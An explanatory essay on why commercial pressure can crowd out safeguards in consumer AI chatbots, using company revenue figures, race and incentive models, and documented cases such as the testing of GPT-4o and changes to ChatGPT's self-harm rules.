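# Profit and Safety in Consumer AI: Do Public-Benefit and Split-Profit Company Structures Resolve the Conflict?

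## Where do profit and safety conflict in consumer AI?

Consumer AI means AI products that the public uses directly, such as chatbots, image generators and companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner). Two of the best-known are the general chatbots ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and Gemini, made by Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet. Google's AI laboratory says it wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and OpenAI's charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Both companies also have to earn money, and the choices that earn the most sometimes leave users with less protection.

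### An example and some terms

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl uses a company's homework chatbot for algebra. Over a few weeks, she starts telling it late at night how unhappy she is, and one evening she writes that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot's response depends on whether, months earlier, the company built a check that spots such messages, stops the friendly chatter and gives her the number of a crisis line.

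That crisis check is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a product. Other safeguards include content filters, age checks and testing before launch. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and launch time a company puts into safeguards. For the crisis check, this covers the engineers and clinicians who design it, the computing power used to scan each message, and perhaps a six-week launch delay while staff test a finished new version of the chatbot.

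An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If the company skips the check, the girl and her family bear most of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the check costs $5 million a year and prevents harm that families would value at $20 million, but the company would pay only $2 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Counting everyone, the benefit of the check exceeds its cost by $15 million, but the company loses $3 million by running it. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will therefore skip it.

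A safeguard is verifiable if someone outside the company can check that it exists and how well it works. The crisis check is only partly verifiable. A researcher can open some accounts, send a few hundred scripted messages and count how often the crisis line appears, but can't find out how often the check misses a real teenager forty minutes into a rambling conversation, because only the company has those records. If parents could tell a good check from a poor one, more of them would pick the chatbot with the good one, and the company's own financial stake would rise above $2 million. While they can't, a reassuring sentence on the company's website may win nearly as much trust for far less money.

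### How the companies earn money

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI earns its money from subscribers, business customers and, since early 2026, advertisers.

Subscribers pay a regular fee for stronger models and higher usage limits. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Google also keeps its best models for people who pay. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that free Gemini accounts lost two of their three models on October 9, 2026, and that Google gave no reason. Alphabet's latest results don't state how many people subscribe or how much the Gemini app earns.

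Businesses pay for staff accounts or for each use of a model inside their own software. They supplied about half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put their share at more than half (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of conflict between profit and safety. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", Landymore writes. In August OpenAI said its ad business was on course for $1 billion a year. By early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annual pace at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That was after the Cyber Monday shopping spike, and the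 pace before the holidays was $2 billion. At either pace, ads bring in only about 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

Alphabet, which owns Google and its Gemini chatbot, gets more than half of its revenue from advertising, although its results don't mention any ads in the Gemini app itself. Of its $127.58 billion in third-quarter revenue, $63.3 billion came from Search and related advertising and $11.2 billion from YouTube ads (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Chief executive Sundar Pichai has described the plan for the AI features in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization" (quoted in Rijo).

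Another difference is that Alphabet makes a profit and OpenAI loses money. Alphabet had operating income of $40.58 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) gives a larger quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, probably because that figure includes costs that the adjusted one leaves out.

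### Which numbers they watch

Consumer AI companies look first at how many users they have. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before. Companies also track engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* quotes Pichai telling investors of "significantly higher engagement per user" in the Gemini app.

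OpenAI prefers to report its revenue as an annualized run rate, which companies usually calculate by extrapolating revenue from a short period to twelve months. Landymore writes that OpenAI instead adds a projection of customers' usage to its revenue from active subscriptions, and that investors have complained that the result is hard to interpret. In October, OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

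Launch timing affects revenue and market share. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI's revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal expectations, partly because its new model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. Google and Amazon had both released well-received models in the previous few weeks. Users can also switch chatbots quickly. The research firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the messages Americans send to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. The 20-point drop is large, though Rijo cautions that Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes or margins of error.

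A crisis check would barely change any of these numbers. If it works, the girl logs off and calls someone, and the homework company records a slightly shorter session.

### Where profit and safety agree

Some safety measures earn back their cost by keeping customers. A chatbot that makes the news for harming a child will lose customers, and the Comscore estimates suggest that they have other chatbots to switch to, though the estimates don't show that anyone switched over safety. But a failure damages a company's reputation only if it becomes public. If the crisis check misses one cry for help in fifty, the company may know, but its customers may never find out.

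Business customers can be more demanding. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its clients doesn't want it to invent a fee or leak an account number. Unlike a parent, the bank can run its own tests before it signs and write penalties into the contract. Serving such customers clearly brings in money. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival for corporate sales, had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, Dina reports, though it and OpenAI count revenue differently. These figures are weaker evidence that reliability drives sales, since Landymore credits Anthropic's lead to its coding tools. The bank is also paying for reliability in banking, and has little reason to ask how the same model treats an unhappy teenager. Better general testing may well carry over from the business product to the consumer one, but the bank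 would probably never order a crisis check designed for teenagers.

Profit and safety mostly stop conflicting when the person who wants protection is also the one paying for it. OpenAI, for example, sells cybersecurity products under a program called Daybreak, and Forlini lists them among the company's major areas of focus. The girl's case is different because she may have a free account and wouldn't think to shop for a crisis check.

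The threat of lawsuits turns part of the externality back into a cost for the company. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products, including claims of psychological manipulation, wrongful death and negligence. In the invented example above, the company expected to pay $2 million for leaving out the $5 million check. If it expected to pay $6 million, the check would be worth building on commercial grounds alone. It is uncertain whether real companies expect to pay that much. A family has to learn what the chatbot wrote, show that it contributed to the harm and then wait for a court, and many families will never sue.

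### Where they part

Profit and safety conflict most plainly over launch delays. A company that spends six weeks testing a new version forgoes six weeks of revenue from it, and loses more if a rival launches in that time. One way to reduce the loss is to announce a model before releasing it widely. Rijo reports that Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026 but at first gave access only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A company that does this can claim the lead in public while it holds back the wider release, though it still gives up some sales.

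Features that hold attention are harder to judge, because the same feature can help and harm. A chatbot that remembers past conversations, writes warmly and ends each answer with a question is a better algebra tutor, but those features also make it easier for a lonely teenager to keep talking until two in the morning. A reminder to take a break, or a rule that the chatbot should point her towards a person she trusts, would almost certainly reduce engagement, because both encourage her to spend time away from the chatbot.

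How much that costs the company depends on how it earns its money. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in nothing directly, so the company has some reason to want shorter sessions. It still wants people to use the product often, because frequent users are more likely to renew. Once the product carries ads, an extra hour also gives the company more chances to show them. Ads make up only 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue, so they can't yet be a dominant pressure on the company, but ad revenue was coming in roughly three times as fast at the start of December as in August, partly because of the holidays.

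Age limits reduce the number of users. If the homework company bars everyone under eighteen, it loses most of its market. If it gives minors a restricted version instead, it has to work out who is a minor. Asking for identity documents drives away adults who don't want to hand them over, and guessing age from the way people write will put some paying adults into the children's version. The company also loses later income if teenagers who take up a competitor's chatbot stay with it as adults.

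Running costs are a less visible source of conflict. A safety check that scans every message adds computing costs, even for users who pay nothing. Google's withdrawal of two models from free Gemini accounts suggests that companies do economize on free users. There is no sign that Google also weakened any safeguards, but they are subject to the same budget pressure.

### Why investors matter, and two proposed remedies

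A company with steady profits could absorb these costs. Most AI developers have less freedom because training and running leading models costs more than their sales bring in, so they depend on investors. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that pace, the money would last just under three years. Ebrahim recounts that OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money its models required.

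OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It has struggled to fill the $20 billion round even after lowering its target. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Even Alphabet has turned to outside money. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

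Investors who put in sums like these expect growth, which they measure by revenue and users. A safeguard that slows growth in either makes the next funding round harder to raise. Lévesque considers this pressure decisive, arguing that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different legal structures but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" when profit and mission conflict.

Her conclusion is most relevant to the first of two proposed remedies, changing a company's structure so that its directors' legal duties, or the people who choose its directors, tie profit to a public purpose. The second is selective free release, in which a company gives away some of its safety tools but keeps its main product commercial. The maker of a homework chatbot, for example, could then install a ready-made crisis check instead of paying to build one.

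## Why does pressure to launch early crowd out safeguards?

### One launch decision

A company with a new chatbot ready can launch it now or wait until its staff finish a safeguard. Waiting reduces the company's profit by D. The safeguard lowers the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by A. The company bears only a share of that harm, s, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If it cares only about profit, it will launch now unless s × A is greater than D.

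Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker of the homework chatbot would lose $40 million by delaying a new version for six weeks. The safeguard would cut the chance that the new version causes $2 billion of harm from 10% to 4%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $80 million, so A is $120 million. If the company bears 20% of the harm, waiting saves it $24 million but costs it $40 million, so it launches without waiting. It would wait only if its share were above one third.

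Companies often bear only a small share of the losses they cause. They have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intergovernmental scientific review. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises this limit for catastrophic failures. If the homework company is worth $300 million, it can bear at most 15% of a $2 billion loss, even if a court orders it to pay more.

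For society as a whole, the calculation includes all of the harm, whoever bears it, and the benefit users lose by going six weeks without a better tutor. It excludes profit that the company loses to a rival, since the rival gains it. Suppose that $25 million of the $40 million in lost profit would go to a rival, the other $15 million would disappear, and users would lose $30 million of benefit. The delay would then cost society $45 million and prevent $120 million of expected harm. Society would be $75 million better off if the company waited, but the company would be $16 million worse off.

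If users lost more than $105 million of benefit from the delay, an early launch would be right for society too. If the customers who leave get an equally dangerous chatbot from the rival, the delay moves some of the harm instead of preventing it, so A is smaller than it looks.

### What a rival adds

Much of D depends on what competitors do. Suppose the homework company has one rival in the same position, and each is deciding whether to wait. If both wait, neither takes customers from the other. Each loses $15 million in sales but avoids $24 million in harm, so each is $9 million better off than if both launched immediately. If only one waits, it also loses $25 million to its rival.

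| The company's gain or loss, in $ million | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +9 | −16 |
| Company launches | +25 | 0 |

The company makes $16 million more by launching, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both launch, and each gives up the $9 million it would have gained if both had waited.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this kind of competition can reduce safety. In the model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster that every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e,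 where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Capabilities range evenly from 0 to a number µ, and a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. On the other side, a team wins one race in n, where n is the number of teams, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

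safety level = µ / (e × n)

and teams choose total safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution.

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can skip precautions to get ahead, and shows that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams compete, differences in capability can matter as much as differences in precautions, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows any team's capability, but two thirds if each knows its own or if both capabilities are public. In the public case, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts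 its precautions to stay in front.

The teams in this model suffer fully from any disaster they cause, yet they still cut safety. A large enough prize for coming first can therefore outweigh even a high s. In the 2025 model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, provided the winner gains a sizeable advantage. A company that waits gives up the prize but remains exposed to its rival's mistakes.

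Several economists have since studied how industry structure affects the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the date of deployment, which is closer to an ordinary product launch. They find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature launches, especially when the companies' technologies are similar. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for future profits, harm to others and the contest with rivals. Harm to others corresponds to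 a low s, and the contest with rivals corresponds to the $25 million in the table.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for these models. Players' choices about safety depended on how their opponent behaved, whether they were ahead or behind, and how the first round had gone. These patterns come from exploratory analyses that weren't planned in advance. The race was also short, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when someone else would get hurt.

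Unlike most of these models, consumer AI has no finish line. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of competition as a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they warn that the first-mover advantage may be weak or absent because later companies can learn from the pioneer. An article in the law and national security outlet Lawfare argues that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person because others use it. ChatGPT's rapid loss of share in the Comscore estimates fits that view. If customers move so easily, a company that launches six weeks late could win many of them back, and its true D may be smaller than its managers fear, but they act on the D they expect.

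### Work that nobody measures

Even a company that wants a good safeguard has to get its staff to build one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such pay argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

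Their formal model describes a building contractor who divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and care over details, which she can't. He earns a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality. The model assumes that he minds only how many hours he works in total, that he will work some hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless to the homeowner if he takes no care. Any bonus makes an hour spent on finishing on time pay more than an hour spent on details, so he spends no time on details and the job becomes worthless. Without a bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides his time and follows the homeowner's instructions. The best contract is therefore a flat wage, even though she could easily measure punctuality.

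A product manager at the homework company is in a similar position if her bonus depends on new users by the end of the quarter. She sees the number of new users every morning, but she can't see whether the crisis check misses one cry for help in fifty or one in ten. She may care a great deal about unhappy teenagers, but if she moves two engineers from the check to the launch, her bonus goes up and nothing she can see gets worse.

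The company could shrink the bonus. It could also give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which supports having a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Such a team will achieve little, though, if the product manager can launch without its approval. Finally, the company could restrict the competing activity, for example by forbidding any launch until the check has passed a set test.

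All of these are harder for a company that depends on outside money, because its investors judge the whole company by users and revenue, just as a product manager is judged.

### Launch now and repair later

Software companies have another reason to launch early: they can repair a product after selling it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a fix costs about the same whether a thousand people use the program or a hundred million do, while a carmaker has to repair every car. A larger market therefore makes it more profitable to release a program with more bugs and patch it later. Spending on patches and launching early also reinforce each other, because a company that can repair its product quickly risks less by launching early.

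In their model, an early launch can benefit society. A monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it sells to fewer people and patching is worth less in a smaller market. With two competitors, the company with the more valuable product launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but customers gain overall because they can use it sooner and get better repairs.

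In the invented example, the same reasoning can instead favor an early launch. Suppose the homework company could launch now and add the safeguard six weeks later, and that only a quarter of the $120 million reduction in harm depends on having the safeguard from the first day. Waiting would then prevent $30 million of expected harm but cost society $45 million, so launching early would be better for society overall.

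Launching early and repairing later works only if the repair arrives. Once the chatbot is on sale, the remaining $90 million of harm reduction is worth $18 million to a company that bears 20% of the harm, so it will finish the safeguard only if that costs less than $18 million. The company also has to notice the problem. Users complain when a program crashes, but a girl whose cry for help got a cheerful reply about algebra probably won't file a report. A patch also protects only later users, and some harms to earlier users, such as suicide, can't be reversed the way a lost file can be restored.

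Chatbots are easy to patch because they run on the company's own computers. *Patching the Cloud*, a later study of release timing, points out that a company selling software this way also bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the program themselves. The company's share rises for defects such as crashes and slow answers, but this doesn't make it pay for what happens to the girl.

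### Quality that buyers can't see

Customers could correct some of this by choosing safer products, if they could recognize them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should sell. But at a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth $1,000 or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000 for it. If the price falls to $750, owners withdraw the cars worth more than that, and the average remaining car is worth about $563 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

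The chatbot market won't vanish in this way, because parents can judge most of what they are buying. They can see whether their daughter's algebra improves, but not how good the crisis check is, so they will pay at most what they believe an average check is worth. A company that builds an excellent one raises the reputation of homework chatbots in general but can't charge extra for it. Akerlof argues that in any market where buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group.

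AI companies may not know how safe their own products are, according to Askell and colleagues, because neural networks (the kind of program behind a chatbot) are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. A company that is too confident in its product's safety will invest too little in safeguards, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone. It also has little commercial reason to find out how safe the product is.

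Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways around the problem, and other economists have suggested nonprofit sellers. A guarantee means little for a crisis check, since no refund makes up for the harm. Brand names work because customers can stop buying from a company that fails them, but they have to hear of the failure first. Licensing, as with doctors, has someone other than the customer judge quality, and that person needs evidence.

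### What makes a safeguard checkable

The homework company will probably cut the safeguards that outsiders can't check first. Suppose the safeguard in the first example has two halves, and each takes three weeks, costs $20 million in lost profit and cuts expected harm by $60 million. One half is a set of controls that parents can see and try out, and the other makes the crisis check more accurate in long conversations. The company bears 20% of the harm, so each half saves it $12 million. The parental controls also attract customers worth $10 million, which makes them worth $22 million to the company, more than they cost, so it builds them. The better crisis check is worth only $12 million to the company, so it drops the check, even though both halves protect children equally well.

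To avoid this, the company would have to give outsiders a way to tell whether the crisis check works. The least expensive way is to publish a test. For example, the company could report that the check in the version now on sale missed 31 of 1,000 simulated cries for help in conversations longer than half an hour. A reviewer could then compare that result with a rival's and try to repeat it. The company would also have to explain how it chose the conversations, because otherwise it could pick easy ones.

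Outside access lets a researcher choose which conversations to test. She needs permission to open many accounts, pose as a fifteen-year-old and publish a bad result without the company's approval. Her scripted messages can't replace the company's records of real conversations. An auditor bound by confidentiality could randomly sample those records, including some that didn't trigger the check, and count how many messages from users seeking help it missed. How far anyone should trust the result depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the company could withhold the findings.

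Incident reports cover what happens after launch. They are useful only if companies define an incident the same way and state how many conversations took place. Otherwise the company that looks hardest for failures will report the most and seem the most dangerous. All this evidence also goes out of date. Test results for a version from March may not hold for the version that replaces it in June, so outsiders need to know when a safeguard changes.

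Measuring a safeguard brings back the problem of teaching to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state exam to improve her performance rating. A company could likewise tune its crisis check to a public list of test messages and leave it weak on other messages. Testers can limit this by keeping some test messages secret and changing them often.

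If companies can easily prove their quality and buyers are attentive, companies can end up disclosing it without any law. Economics lecture notes from MIT present this "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. The company with the best crisis check publishes its miss rate. Parents then suspect that the silent companies are worse than average, so the second-best company publishes too, and eventually only the worst has a reason to stay silent. The weak point for crisis checks is that parents would have to notice when a company had published nothing.

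### Does safety sell?

Pressure to launch early would matter much less if safety sold well enough. For that to happen, according to Askell and colleagues, companies and customers must both know how safe the product is, and customers must prefer safer products and act on that preference. They also ask why drug makers, who gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug makers bear much more of the cost of a failure. Drug makers therefore have a high s in the launch decision, which courts and regulators took decades to build up.

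An economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the objection more support. In it, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier decides how much safety training to pay for, and each agency then negotiates a fee and can add its own training. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, that agency suffers the loss and its rivals benefit. Competition therefore leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little because the agencies keep part of the gain from its work.

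Like a bank's demand for a reliable chatbot, this does little for the girl with the homework chatbot. In Tsoy's model, agencies bear the costs of their own accidents, which are lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. The homework company serves the girl directly, so no agency would lose money if the crisis check failed. Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

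### What delay costs users

The launch decision also has to account for the harm that delay can cause. Suppose the homework company's safeguard cut the chance of a $2 billion harm only from 10% to 9%. The reduction in expected harm, A, would be $20 million, so a six-week delay that costs society $45 million would be a mistake. The monopolist in Arora and colleagues' model also waits too long. Competition doesn't always prevent this, since Choi and colleagues find that a company may also delay to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

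This objection is strongest for products that offer something people can't get elsewhere, such as a chatbot that gives sound medical advice where there are no doctors. It is weaker for an upgrade such as the homework company's new version, because students still have the old one during testing and lose only the improvement. The objection also doesn't justify the way companies decide when to launch. The profit-seeking company compares D with s × A, which includes users' benefit only as far as they pay for it, so it will sometimes launch early even when that doesn't help the public.

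### Could companies agree to wait?

Both companies in the table would gain from waiting together, so they have some reason to make a deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they made this argument. In its July 2019 summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, OpenAI warned that competition could cause AI companies "to under-invest in safety".

According to Askell and colleagues, a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to cooperate, gains a lot if both do, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by cheating, and loses a lot if neither cooperates. Each condition except trust corresponds to a cell in the table. With the invented numbers, trust isn't enough, because even if the homework company is certain that its rival will wait, it earns $25 million by launching and $9 million by waiting. A $20 million penalty for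 launching without the safeguard would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, because launching would then earn only $5 million if the rival waits and lose $20 million if it doesn't.

Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly, because a company that cheats on one launch can expect its rival to retaliate on the next. They recommend correcting false beliefs about the race, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. Companies would still compete on everything else. However, competition authorities might see an agreement about launch dates as a cartel.

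In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm keeps going as long as further progress raises its profits faster than it adds risk. For instance, it continues if another month would add 3% to all future profits and a 2% chance of disaster. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops as well.

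Whether the firms stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped and how much they trust each other. If each firm learns immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they learn slowly, they may race until the disaster happens, and if trust is also low, they always do. At middling levels of trust, learning faster can make matters worse for a while, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model want to stop because the disaster would ruin them too. A chatbot that fails some unhappy teenagers won't ruin its maker, so the table is the better guide to ordinary consumer harms, and a deal would need a penalty as well as good information.

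In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information made the race worse. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are, so a leader knows when it has to hurry, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped. Companies that want to cooperate should therefore show each other their safeguards and their pauses, which they can do without revealing how close they are to their next model.

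Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly in part because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the program and punish companies that break its rules. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence about whether such measures work in the long term.

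## What do documented cases show about launch pressure?

If the economic models are right, companies that sell AI to the public will often launch before their safeguards are ready, and the first safeguards they cut will be the ones outsiders can't check. Five cases are documented well enough to compare with that prediction. Three involve ChatGPT, one involves Meta's chatbots, and one involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

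The evidence varies in strength. A company has little reason to admit a mistake it didn't make. Internal documents show what employees wrote at the time, but someone chose which ones to release. Press reports often rely on anonymous staff. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is weaker than sworn testimony because the people suing can allege things they believe but haven't yet proved.

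### The launch of GPT-4o

The best-known claim about a rushed launch comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Sam Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14, and that he moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to May 13. They also allege that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. No court has tested these allegations, and the Raines cite only "reports" for the claim that the safety evaluation was shortened.

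In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Testers finished in one week despite complaints from employees, many of whom still expected the model to pass.

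This account supports the claims about the single week and the fixed date, but it doesn't mention Google's event or any plan for months of testing. There is therefore much less evidence for the most damaging part of the allegation, that OpenAI gave up months of testing to beat a rival by one day.

OpenAI disputed the criticism but did not dispute that the testing took one week. A member of its preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, told the Post anonymously that the time was sufficient but "squeezed", and that this was "not the best way to do it". He had realized in April that time would be short, and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities.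 A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She added that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan made it easier to act on a bad test result. OpenAI would have given up the better model but kept its launch date, so its leaders had less reason to dismiss a warning. The plan did not help with problems that a week of testing was too short to find.

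More time for these tests probably wouldn't have protected Adam Raine either, because they concerned dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Raines have more relevant evidence in test scores that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but scored 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The longer test may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions.

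On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This is the weakness that an outsider would struggle to find in the homework chatbot's crisis check. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", so it is unclear whether anyone there knew it in May 2024.

The Raines also argue that the rush drove out OpenAI's leading safety researchers. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, did resign within days of the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Two of their other examples are weaker. Ilya Sutskever's resignation became public the day after the launch, but he had been absent since the previous November, according to the Sun Journal report. William Saunders, who complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had left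 in February, three months before GPT-4o came out.

### ChatGPT's rules on self-harm

The Raines also claim that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to keep people talking. They quote three versions of the rules, which are good evidence of what changed, but the motive is still an allegation.

| Date | What OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to do | How the Raines interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | A ban on any discussion of self-harm |
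| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where applicable, and don't change or quit the conversation | OpenAI drops the ban to increase engagement |
| February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm, take extra care in risky situations, try to prevent imminent harm, and never change or quit the conversation | OpenAI weakens the rules again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

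The Raines interpret the 2022 rule more broadly than its wording. A girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the rule may not have covered her. They also quote the 2024 rule selectively at the start of the *First Amended Complaint*. They include the instructions to make users feel heard and to stay in the conversation, but leave out the instructions to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. They quote the full passage later.

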